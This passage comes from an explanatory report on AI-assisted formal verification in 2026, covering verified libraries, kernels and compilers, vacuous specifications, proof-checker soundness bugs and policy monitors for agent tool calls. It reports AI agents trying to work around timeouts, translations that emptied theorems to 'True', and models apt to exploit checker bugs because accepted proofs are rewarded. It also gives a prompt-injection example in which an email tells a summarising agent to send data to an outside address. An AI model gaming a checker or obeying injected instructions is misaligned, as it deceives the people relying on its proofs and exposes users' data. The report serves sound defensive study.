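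The choice of OSS-Fuzz largely solved the problem of the missing specification. To fuzz a library, somebody first has to write a fuzz test, a short program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. For an image library, it might look like this:

```
entry_point(data, size):
    image := decode(data, size)
    if image exists:
        release(image)
```

Since a fuzzer counts any crash as a failure, the test already comes with much of what a specification needs: a way to call the library and a definition of failure. To get a theorem, one replaces "for each input the fuzzer tried" with "for every input". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on inputs under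 64 MB. In outline, then, the theorem for one entry point is:

for every byte string d shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program, given d in the modelled machine, exits normally.

Even with the size limit, the number of such strings has more than 150 million digits.

Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and then wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the study. The proofs cover 239 entry points and total about 180 million lines, roughly 14 times the length of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines.

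A proof attempt fails if the program can crash, so the work also found bugs, hundreds of them according to РБК-Украина. In one, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of working memory. Years of fuzzing probably missed it because fuzzers tend to use short inputs so that they can run more of them. A third, an out-of-bounds read, depended on the order of operations on file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to its open files. The study also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser. Claude fixed bugs itself and wrote new proofs for the corrected software, so some of the theorems are about patched versions.

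This work verifies an average of about two entry points per library, not whole libraries. Each theorem covers only the functions that its fuzz test calls, in the way that the test calls them, so an application that calls other functions, or the same ones in a different order, gets no guarantee. A program can also exit normally and still give the wrong answer. A decoder that returned a black square for every image would satisfy the theorem above. The property is stronger where a fuzz test asserts something about results, for example that compressing a file and decompressing it again restores the original, because the proof must then show that the assertion never fails.

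The theorems also hold only for single-threaded programs that are compiled for RISC-V (an open processor design), linked into one self-contained file, and run on a model of Linux. Most servers and phones use x86 or ARM processors, so they run different binaries of these libraries. The theorems do not cover those binaries, but a proof about one binary is still informal evidence about the others, since a bug in the source will often show up on every processor.

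Even so, proving the absence of crashes is very valuable for a library that parses untrusted files, because a memory error can let an attacker take over the program that uses the library. Anthropic and Theorem both have a commercial interest in the method, though Rocq checked the proofs.

### A decompression library, one function at a time

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) covered far less code than the Anthropic study but proved more about it. They worked on the C source of liblzma, the compression library behind the widely used xz tools, using the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a separation logic for C inside Rocq. They had also considered SQLite, the programming language Lua and the compression library Brotli, but those were too large or relied on C features that VST doesn't support.

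The decoder sometimes has to repeat earlier output. If the output ends in "a", the instruction "go back 1 byte and copy 5" adds five more, because the copy reads bytes that it has just written. The earlier output is stored in a circular buffer, so a copy may also wrap from the end of the buffer to the start. The proof has to show that each of these accesses stays inside the buffer.

People first wrote and reviewed a model, a short functional program in Rocq that describes what each C function should compute. They then wrote a contract for each function, with a precondition about the memory the function owns and a postcondition requiring its result to agree with the model. Claude Code agents wrote the proofs that the C code meets the contracts. An agent that found a goal impossible to prove could suggest an exact change to the contract, but a person had to approve it. One such case led to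 a corrected loop invariant for the part of the decoder that can pause partway through a chunk of data and resume later.

Size caused most of the trouble. The largest function, `lzma_decode`, has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268 lines, or more than 500 per line of code. Checking a single file could take hours and 20 GB of memory, which made the usual cycle of writing, checking and repairing far too slow. The team built a tool that moves one goal from a large proof into its own file, so that several agents can work at once. It also kept the checker running between attempts so that an agent only had to recheck what it had changed. Agents sometimes mistook timeouts for faults in the tools and tried to work around them, until the team added an automatic reminder that the proof was the cause.

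The team completed proofs for 27 functions in 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. Of these functions, 22 make up the decoder components the team set out to cover. For each function, the theorem rules out invalid memory access and guarantees that any result the function returns agrees with the model, but it doesn't establish that the function ever returns. Each proof also assumes the contracts of the functions it calls, and the individual theorems alone do not guarantee that separately maintained contracts are compatible. The project did not cover the code that parses the .xz file format or any of the compression code.

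The team also had to rewrite `lzma_decode` because VST cannot handle its original control flow, in which a branch jumps into the middle of a loop. The theorem is therefore about the rewritten version, which the team intended to be equivalent to the original.

The verification exposed undefined behaviour in how the decoder handles empty input. The decoder adds zero to a null pointer (one that points to nothing) and subtracts one null pointer from another. Both operations give zero on ordinary processors, so a proof about the compiled code could succeed without revealing the problem. But the C standard left these operations undefined, and a future compiler could exploit that, so source-level proof has the advantage here.

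In 2024, an attacker planted a backdoor in the xz library through its release and build process, as Shlyakhtun and colleagues note. A proof about clean source code doesn't apply to a binary that the build process has altered. A proof about the shipped binary would at least cover the right file, but a proof of memory safety might still succeed despite the backdoor, because a backdoor can be memory-safe.

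### A small operating system, down to the processor

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the compiled binary of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel from MIT. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Zeldovich also co-wrote the Anthropic study, so the two projects are not fully independent evidence.

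A kernel is harder to reason about than a file parser because so much happens at once. The proof accounts for eight processor cores running simultaneously, devices writing to memory on their own, interrupts arriving between any two steps and power failing at any moment. It uses a description of the processor based on the official RISC-V model, with added models of shared memory, the disk and the other devices. The proof starts from the exact bytes of the kernel file and disk image, so the compiler, the linker and the program that builds the disk image need not be trusted.

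The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. If the user writes a word to a file and the power fails after the file is safely stored, the word must still be there after a restart. Proving this required showing that the kernel manages memory, processes, files and interrupts correctly, and that the small command-line programs also work correctly. No program a user runs can corrupt the kernel.

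The authors, two experts in operating systems, used Claude Code extensively to write the proofs and intermediate specifications. But they decided what to prove and how to break it up, planned the whole approach in considerable detail, and were heavily involved in designing its layers and specifications. Their prompts came to about three times the length of the paper.

The project took 102 days, including building the framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Even allowing for the differences between the kernels and the theorems, this is far less work than the 20 person-years seL4 took.

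The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official processor model, which is part of what a binary-level proof relies on. Moving a proof down to machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base but makes the result depend more heavily on the processor model.

The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Running xv6 in an emulator confirmed that it does respond. The proof doesn't establish that one process cannot learn another's secrets, which matters a lot on a shared machine. It also assumes a model of shared memory, so the result holds only for hardware that behaves like that model.

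### A verified compiler in a second proof assistant

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Its first verified version took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the verified part of a recent version (149,038 lines of Rocq) to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents in parallel.

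The central theorem has the form

compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ every behaviour of a is a behaviour that p allows

where p is the C program and a the assembly code. The guarantee lapses once p does something undefined. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so the team ran the compiler on CompCert's own tests and on several larger programs, and it passed them all.

Both the specification and the proofs already existed in this case, which makes the task much easier than verifying a compiler from scratch. The danger was that an agent could mistranslate a theorem and then prove the wrong statement, and Lean would accept the proof. Before the main proof work began, a first review by other agents found 1,091 theorem statements that the translation had reduced to "True", which is trivially provable, even though the project had compiled without errors. After 11 rounds of review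 and repair, agents proved all 4,908 obligations on the team's list.

The human's role differed from that in the xv6 project. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. CompCert's original developers had already made most of the difficult design decisions, so the expert could concentrate on organising the work.

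Wang and colleagues ran the Lean and Rocq versions of the compiler on more than 18,000 programs and found identical intermediate code in every case, but no machine-checked proof connects the two versions. As in CompCert itself, the theorem covers only the steps after the C code has been parsed and before the assembler and linker run, so the verified compiler still relies on unverified software at both ends.

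The team then tested whether an agent could improve the compiler without breaking its proof. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, had 24 hours of active work on each version. On a set of 29 small tests, programs compiled with the resulting Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled with the original compiler, against 2.3% less for the Rocq version. The correctness theorem still held in both. This is weak evidence that Lean suits agents better, because each version had only one run and the compilers differed somewhat from the start. The more useful finding is that an agent could change a large verified program and repair its proof within a day or so, since existing software keeps changing and its proof has to be updated to match.

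### What each result covers

Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen maintains verified open-source libraries, argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers should explain exactly what they verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. The four main projects compare as follows on these three points.

| Project | Property proved | Level | Who wrote the specification | What stayed unproved |
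|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem, 123 libraries | Normal exit at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB | Binary (RISC-V) | Claude, from existing fuzz tests | Correct output beyond the tests' assertions; other functions, processors and multi-threaded use |
| Shlyakhtun and colleagues, liblzma | Memory safety, and agreement with a model whenever a function returns | Source (C) | People, with changes proposed by agents | Termination; .xz parsing; compression; the compiled library |
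| Kaashoek and Zeldovich, xv6 | Only permitted console output; kernel integrity, including after power failures | Binary (RISC-V) | The two authors, with Claude Code helping on intermediate specifications | That the system ever responds; secrecy between processes |
| Wang and colleagues, CompCert4Lean | Assembly code preserves the meaning of the C program | Source of the compiler (Lean) | CompCert's developers, in a translation by agents | Parsing, assembling and linking; equivalence with the Rocq version |

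## What a checked proof can still get wrong

A program with a valid proof can still misbehave if some part of the proof's trusted base is wrong. In 2026, researchers found such faults in specifications, simplified models of programs, a proof checker and a runtime. They found some of these faults with the same AI models that write proofs.

### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

A vacuous specification is one so weak that wrong programs also satisfy it. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest element of an array, and it submits this Dafny file:

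```
predicate MaxCorrect(a: array<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the file even though its method for finding an array's largest element returns 0 for 5, 3, 7, because the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. The postcondition also rules out the correct program, which returns −2 for −5, −2, −7. A loop of checking and repair would therefore reward a model for replacing correct code with wrong code.

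Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use an example like this one to split the word "verified" into three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the file?
- Does at least one postcondition refer to a predicate or function that the specification defines?
- Does the specification match the requirement?

For the file above, the answers are yes, yes and no. Many published evaluations report only whether the verifier accepts.

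To measure how much the answers can differ, the researchers reproduced Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and Dafny's compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise. A small script then searched every accepted file for a postcondition that refers to the specification.

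| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the file (share of all attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| File has any postcondition (share of accepted files) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| A postcondition refers to the specification (share of accepted files) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Program passed the tests (share of all attempts) | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval files had no postcondition. The example in the model's prompt also has none, and instead gives the expected results as `expect` statements in a test routine. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. For these files, Dafny proved that the methods terminate and avoid errors such as reading past the end of an array, but not that they return the right answers.

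The 1.9% somewhat overstates the problem. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` can be meaningful but fails their check because it names no predicate from the specification. The check would accept a postcondition that names a predicate that is always true. The 5.3% is a fairer measure of how many files stated anything about the result. The test results are more informative. On LiveCodeBench v6, the hardest set, more than a third of the accepted programs that the researchers could run failed the tests.

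Programs with a postcondition passed the tests 6.5 to 14 percentage points less often than programs without one. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that writing them harms the code.

The researchers' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. They added this check after about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted in an earlier version turned out to lack such a reference. VCG translates the verified Dafny code into Rust, and some programs still failed hidden tests even though Dafny had verified every component. The failure rate was 11.5% of 1,080 such programs on a set of basic Rust exercises and 14.8% of 1,545 on the LeetCode part of VeriContest. Some of these failures may come from the translation or from errors in the tests, so they are not all evidence of bad specifications.

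A more direct test of the specifications gave a worse result. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed both Dafny and the hidden tests, only 535 also had specifications that passed VeriContest's own checks. In the other 59%, the program was probably right, but its specification accepted wrong answers, rejected right ones or made the wrong assumptions about the input. In all, about a third of the programs that VCG could have presented as fully verified passed both the hidden tests and the specification checks. The study used only Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

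A specification can also be vacuous because its assumptions can never be true. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. One model received a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model wrote the step as a theorem about natural numbers x. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and Lean can prove it.

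A proof about a program is vacuous if no input satisfies the program's precondition. A simple safeguard is to require one concrete input that meets the precondition, though this won't catch a precondition that excludes only the difficult inputs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

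### Ways to check a specification

VeriContest checks a postcondition by trying it on outputs known to be right or wrong. It turns the postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. `MaxCorrect` fails this test because it accepts a wrong output (0 for the array 5, 3, 7) and rejects a right one (−2 for the array −5, −2, −7). The method takes little effort once examples exist, but it can find only the faults that those examples expose. It also needs a postcondition that a computer can evaluate, so a claim about all whole numbers must first be limited to a finite range.

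Another method is to put a bug in the program deliberately and see whether the proof still succeeds. Suppose the specification of the array program requires m to be at least as large as every element, but doesn't require m to be in the array. If we change the line `m := a[i]` to `m := a[i] + 1`, the program returns 10 for the array 3, 9, 2. The proof still succeeds, which is a sign that the specification is missing something. If the specification also requires m to be in the array, the proof fails.

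A proof that still succeeds after the program is changed does not always reveal a gap in the specification, because some changes are harmless. For example, if we replace `a[i] > m` with `a[i] >= m`, the program still returns the right answer. Somebody has to tell such cases apart from real gaps. A failed proof is also ambiguous, because the change may have broken an invariant the proof relied on without violating the specification. This method, which programmers call mutation, compares the specification with the program, so it cannot detect a misunderstanding that is present in both.

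For users who can't read logic, a model can restate the specification in plain language and ask for approval. But the restatement may describe what the specification should require rather than what it does require. A model given the name `MaxCorrect` may well report that "m is the largest element". Replacing the names with neutral ones before asking for the restatement reduces this risk, as does asking for examples of outputs that the specification allows. A second model helps somewhat as a reviewer, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

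Another option is to write specifications in a small formal language that reads almost like English, rather than in general logic. Such a language covers one kind of task, such as configuring servers. A user might approve the statement "this file exists and only the administrator can change it", and a verifier would check the AI-generated script against that exact statement, with no translation in between. However, the language can express only what its designers foresaw. The verifier also needs a description of how the servers behave, such as where each version of Linux keeps its settings, and any mistake in that description carries over into the result.

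### When the proof is about a model

Even a good specification is of limited use if the proof is about something other than the program. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Given a couple of short prompts, Claude described the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. This led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs, including race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events).

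Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call AI-assisted formalisation an excellent way to find more, but they object to the idea that it shows the code to be correct. When Claude reads a program and writes a Lean version of it, the Lean version is Claude's interpretation. It may leave out an error path, or assume that a function never gets called again while it is still running. If so, a proof about the Lean version doesn't show that the original program is correct.

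This weakness has little effect on bug-finding, because a developer can check each suspected bug in the real code, but there is no such check for a claim that no bugs remain. Cherny's 16 fixes are therefore good evidence that the method finds bugs, but weak evidence of how many are left.

Two employees of Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argue that models and specifications need expert attention. That argument suits their employer's business, but their evidence comes from academic tests. In one, the team behind a benchmark called SysMoBench asked Claude for a TLA+ model of how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In a model of ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates servers, the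 AI stored votes in a set, which kept outdated votes that the real code overwrites. Across leading AI models, the system descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

A mechanical translator is safer than a language model because it applies the same rules every time, so correcting one rule corrects every program that used it. Engineers can also prove the translator correct, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler. Where the only model of the program was written by hand or by AI, Tolmach and Klaus suggest fuzzing the program by running it and the model on the same generated inputs and checking its results against the model's.

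### Bugs in the proof checker

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A single one is enough to undermine every proof the checker accepts, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof and reported that it relied on no axioms. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains the fault and demonstrates it again with a proof that 0 = 1.

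In Lean, a projection takes one field out of a structured value, much as a program might read the date from an invoice. Each projection works on a particular type of value, but in some nested type definitions the kernel did not check that the value had the right type. The forged proof combined this gap with two expressions that had the same hash, a short fingerprint that the kernel relied on in this part of the code. As a result, the kernel treated a value of one type as if it had another, and a contradiction followed.

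Another user traced the disproof to the kernel on 28 July. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, submitted a fix the same day, and the next day's development build included it. Every earlier version of Lean 4 had the fault.

A second checker, Nanoda, also accepted the Collatz disproof. Slides from Lean (2026) list Nanoda among several independent kernels besides the official one, and it is written in a different programming language. Independent kernels normally offer good protection because two separate programs rarely contain the same mistake.

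A user is very unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, because the attack needs a carefully built hash collision and a malicious program that runs inside Lean while it processes the file. However, such a program could arrive unnoticed in a third-party library. AI systems are a bigger worry, because they may try anything that gets a proof accepted. De Moura expects more such cases, and Brossard quotes him as saying "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". A model trained against a faulty kernel could learn to exploit it, much as Tan's models learned to exploit weak specifications.

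### Compiled code and the runtime

Some basic functions in Lean have both a logical definition, which proofs are about, and faster compiled code, which is what runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function whose two versions gave different results. When a program tried to read one byte at an astronomically large position in a string, the logical definition returned the empty string and the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits, which sells security audits, found the fault while trying out an AI code-review tool with GPT-5.6.

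A mismatch between Lean's compiled code and its kernel allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a question by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work through it. The command could prove that a certain substring was not empty, while ordinary evaluation could prove that it was empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so this one could be used to prove Fermat's theorem or its negation.

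The bug was outside Lean's kernel, and anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the proof would have seen an extra one, which states that the compiled code gave the right answer. A project can protect its theorems by refusing proofs that depend on this axiom, but its programs are still at risk. Someone could correctly prove a theorem about a program that uses the string function, without `native_decide`, and the compiled program could still behave differently. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

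A more serious fault lay in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems has the form

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data under one gigabyte. The author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that nothing would suggest that the code was free of bugs, and asked a Claude agent to attack what remained. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran some 106 million fuzz tests. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a very good result for a compression library.

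The fuzzing did expose an overflow in the runtime's memory allocation. To store n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for bookkeeping and allocates the total. The addition uses 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime allocates only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes, which can let an attacker corrupt memory. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger the fault by listing an enormous size for its contents. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, so none of these programs' proofs could have revealed the fault.

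The agent also found that a ZIP file with a false stated size could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the code that reads ZIP files, and it passed on the stated size without comparing it with the file's actual size.

The round-trip theorem wouldn't have covered these attacks even with a perfect runtime, because it concerns only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker sends other data. The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. Lean-zip is not such a program, since its developers also proved other properties, such as the correctness of its checksums, and it passed zlib's test suite. But a reader who saw only the theorem could easily think it guarantees more than it does.

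### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

The most heated argument about verified code in 2026 was about libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that Cryspen maintained. Most of the criticism came from Nadim Kobeissi and the company he founded, Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits.

In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the cause was replacement code for processors that lack a particular instruction. Nobody had verified this code, which passed the wrong arguments and corrupted later calculations. Bhargavan acknowledged that he had introduced the bug and that the machines he tested on never ran the replacement code.

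Symbolic Software then reported five more faults. In hpke-rs, for example, a 32-bit counter numbered the messages. A repeated number can let an attacker read or forge messages, but in production builds the counter silently went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Symbolic Software says formal verification is not designed to catch faults like these. That seems wrong for the counter at least. Nobody had tried to prove that the numbers never repeat, but an attempt would have failed and exposed the fault.

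Bhargavan replied that verification had worked as intended. His best evidence is HACL*, an older library he helped create, which Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the supporting code. If most bugs turn up in the supporting code, which is a little over 1% of the total, reviewers can focus there. He added that libcrux was still in pre-release, that its documentation listed which parts Cryspen had proved, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

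Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* took up that challenge with three examples from ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. The simplest concerns a function that expands a compressed number y of d bits. The standard requires 3329 · y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round by integer division, one adds half the divisor first:

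(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Adding 1664 is right for the compression function just above it in the file, which divides by 3329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 when the answer should be 0. Symbolic Software claims the result is wrong for every input at each of the five values of d it lists. This is slightly exaggerated, since both formulas give 0 for d = 11 and y = 0.

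In the second example, the specification for encryption was also wrong. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a different representation to multiply them quickly and must convert the result back before adding anything to it. The specification left out the conversion back, although the Rust code and the English comment beside the code both included it. A reviewer who relied on the comment would have missed the error, as can also happen with plain-language restatements.

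In the remaining example, a lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit in a single bit. Somebody had apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit version of the function without changing the bound.

All three mistakes survived because the build system did not check the relevant proofs. By default, it accepted the proofs for a list of slow-to-verify modules without running them. Symbolic Software found no automated process in the repository that changed this setting, yet Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan had written that all the code must pass verification before any change joins the library. If Symbolic Software's account is right, that was not true of these modules. His reply predates the three examples, so it doesn't address them.

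The Rust code was correct in the cases where the specification was wrong, so an attempt to prove that the two matched would have failed, and somebody would have had to find out why. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specifications. None of the three mistakes gave users a wrong result, and they are better evidence against Cryspen's documentation than against its code or formal verification.

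*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the total to thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications or proofs. One of these was a wrong specification of multiplication in the code for ML-DSA, a signature standard. Cryspen's proofs had taken that specification as an axiom. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed considerably in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran those proofs automatically.

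The two sides also argued over disclosure. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and later adopted the same fixes. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026), a public vulnerability record from August, lists several of the reported bugs as fixed.

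### Three kinds of failure

In some of these cases, the theorem was false, and either a checker accepted it or nobody ran the check. In others, the theorem was true but irrelevant to what the user needed. In the rest, the fault lay in something the theorem did not cover.

| Kind of failure | Cases | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem | 0 = 1, proved through the kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof; the contradiction about a string behind the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem; Cryspen's lemma about 12-bit numbers; the claim that its correct ML-KEM code met the two wrong specifications | Running every proof on a corrected checker and listing the axioms |
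| True but irrelevant theorem | `MaxCorrect`; the step that assumes 3ˣ = 5; proofs about a model of etcd that doesn't match etcd; the two specification errors in HACL* | Examples of right and wrong outputs, mutation, a person reading the specification, and comparing the model with the program |
| Fault outside the theorem | Lean's memory overflow; lean-zip's file reader; libcrux's replacement code; the message counter in hpke-rs | Testing and fuzzing the complete program, or extending the proof |

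Faults outside the theorem seem to be the most common in software people have verified by hand. They account for nine of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities and for most of the bugs Bhargavan describes in HACL*. Hillel Wayne writes in the newsletter Computer Things that bugs in the prover are far rarer than any other cause of faults.

AI-written proofs may well have a different mix of errors. HACL*'s developers had no reason to trick their checker, whereas rewarding a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for tricking the checker. Models also write many more specifications than experts ever did, and the results from VCG suggest that a large share of these are wrong. False theorems are easier to clean up than true but irrelevant ones, because anyone can rerun a saved proof once the checker is fixed, which can expose a false theorem but not an irrelevant one.

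## Checking an agent's answers and actions against formal rules

Nobody can prove all of an agent's work correct in advance, but a program can check every tool call against a policy just before the call runs. This check amounts to a small proof about one request whose values are already known. It is usually fast, but unlike a proof about a program, it covers only that request.

A typical policy check has five steps:

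1. The agent proposes a tool call, or a plan made up of several.
2. A program puts the proposal into a structured form, such as a tool name and a list of arguments.
3. A solver tests it against written rules and known facts.
4. The checker allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person.
5. The checker stores the verdict in the audit trail, with the facts behind it.

The trusted base includes the rules, the facts and the checker but not the agent, so the check still works if the agent is confused or is following an attacker's instructions.

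### A refund agent

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds under three rules. A refund may not exceed the amount paid, the order must be at most 30 days old, and any refund over $500 needs a named approver. Let r be the refund, p the amount paid and d the age of the order in days, and let a be true if the records name an approver. The rules are then:

R = (r ≤ p) and (d ≤ 30) and (if r > 500 then a)

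As in program verification, the solver looks for a counterexample. It takes the facts of the request and tries to make the negation of R true:

(r > p) or (d > 30) or (r > 500 and not a)

If it can't, the checker allows the refund.

If the agent requests a $120 refund with no approver, on a $180 order from 12 days ago, the negation becomes "120 > 180, or 12 > 30, or 120 > 500 and there is no approver". All three parts are false, so the checker allows the refund.

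The agent then requests $640 on an $800 order from 41 days ago, again with no approver. The second and third parts are now true, so the checker refuses the request. A manager could supply the missing approval, but the order would still be too old. If the order were 21 days old, only the approval would be missing, and the checker would send the request to a manager.

A few lines of ordinary code could do the same job when every value is known, but a solver is more useful when a fact is missing. If the database returns no order date, the solver can assign any value to d. It finds that d = 31 makes the negation true, so the checker blocks the refund. If the program had instead tested whether the facts were compatible with R, the solver could have assigned d = 10, and the refund would have gone through.

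A solver can also test the rules before anyone uses them. We might check whether two refunds on one order can each satisfy R but together exceed the amount paid. Two refunds of $100 on a $150 order do. To fix this, we add a variable s for the sum already refunded and replace r with s + r. The new rule also stops the agent from splitting a large refund to avoid approval.

The facts a checker uses must come from somewhere other than the agent, since an agent that has read a forged email may report that a manager approved a refund. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a checker that takes facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages. It also accepts each confirmation for only one action, so one "yes" cannot authorise two changes.

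### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches a system's actions and stops it before a forbidden one. The computer scientist Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. More precisely, a policy is a safety property if every execution σ that breaks it satisfies the following condition:

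for some i, every possible continuation of the first i steps of σ also breaks the policy.

"No refund over $500 without an approver" is a safety property, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo a breach. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is not a safety property, because the refund could still arrive, however long the customer has waited. Adding a 14-day deadline makes it one, because the rule has definitely been broken if the refund hasn't arrived by then. But a monitor that can only refuse actions still couldn't enforce the deadline, because it can't issue the refund itself. Theorists later proved that monitors that can also insert actions can enforce more than safety properties.

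The same English sentence can describe a policy of either type. *MANTRA: Synthesizing SMT-Validated Compliance Benchmarks* (2026) presents a method for turning business rules into formulas for the solver Z3. One of its rules is that assigning a warehouse picker must follow a stock check. If this means "no assignment without an earlier check", a monitor can enforce it by looking back through the calls so far, but if it means "every check must lead to an assignment", a monitor that only refuses calls cannot enforce it.

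Schneider also points out that ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property. A monitor that refuses everything therefore satisfies every safety property, so a low violation rate means little unless we also know how often the monitor refuses legitimate requests.

Some false refusals are unavoidable when the aim is to keep information secret. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the system would have sent if the secret had been different, which a monitor can't determine from a single execution. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading this file", which also blocks harmless messages.

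### Proving a plan before it runs

Schneider's limit doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program's text, because they can reason about all its possible executions. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the programming-language designer Meijer proposed using this kind of analysis to check agents' plans. The agent writes its whole plan as a small program in a restricted format, instead of calling tools one by one, and a verifier checks the program before anything runs.

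Meijer's main example is an agent that summarises a user's emails. One email contains a prompt injection, which is text meant to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions, in this case to send the summary to an outside address. Under Meijer's design, the agent writes its plan before it reads any email, so the injected text cannot add a step. If an attacker influences the plan itself, for example through a misleading tool description, the verifier can find the data path from the mailbox to an outside address and reject the plan.

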